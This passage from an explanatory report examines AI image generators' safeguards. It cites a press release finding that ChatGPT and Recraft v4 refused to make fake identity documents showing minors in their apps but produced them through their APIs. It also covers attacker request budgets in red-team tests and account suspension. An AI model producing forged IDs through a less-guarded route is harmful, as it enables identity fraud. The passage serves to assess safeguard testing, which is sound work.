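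Safeguards may also differ between a company's app and its API. AI or Not's *92% of Leading AI Image Generation Models Generate Fake Government IDs* (2026), a press release, reports that ChatGPT and Recraft v4 refused to make identity documents showing minors in their apps but made them through their APIs. AI or Not sells tools that detect AI-generated content, and its headline is misleading because 92% is the share of 75 attempts that worked, not the share of models. If the apps do refuse requests that the APIs accept, though, White Circle's API results may overstate the risk in the apps.

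Tests like these also show little about what happens to the attacker's account. Villa and colleagues assumed an attacker who could make unlimited requests, and White Circle's budget allowed 4,000 pictures per product. Account suspensions would slow such a search without changing the measured success rate per prompt. OpenAI says it reviews conversations after the fact and sometimes suspends accounts, but it describes this only for biological misuse and doesn't say how many requests an account can make before that happens.
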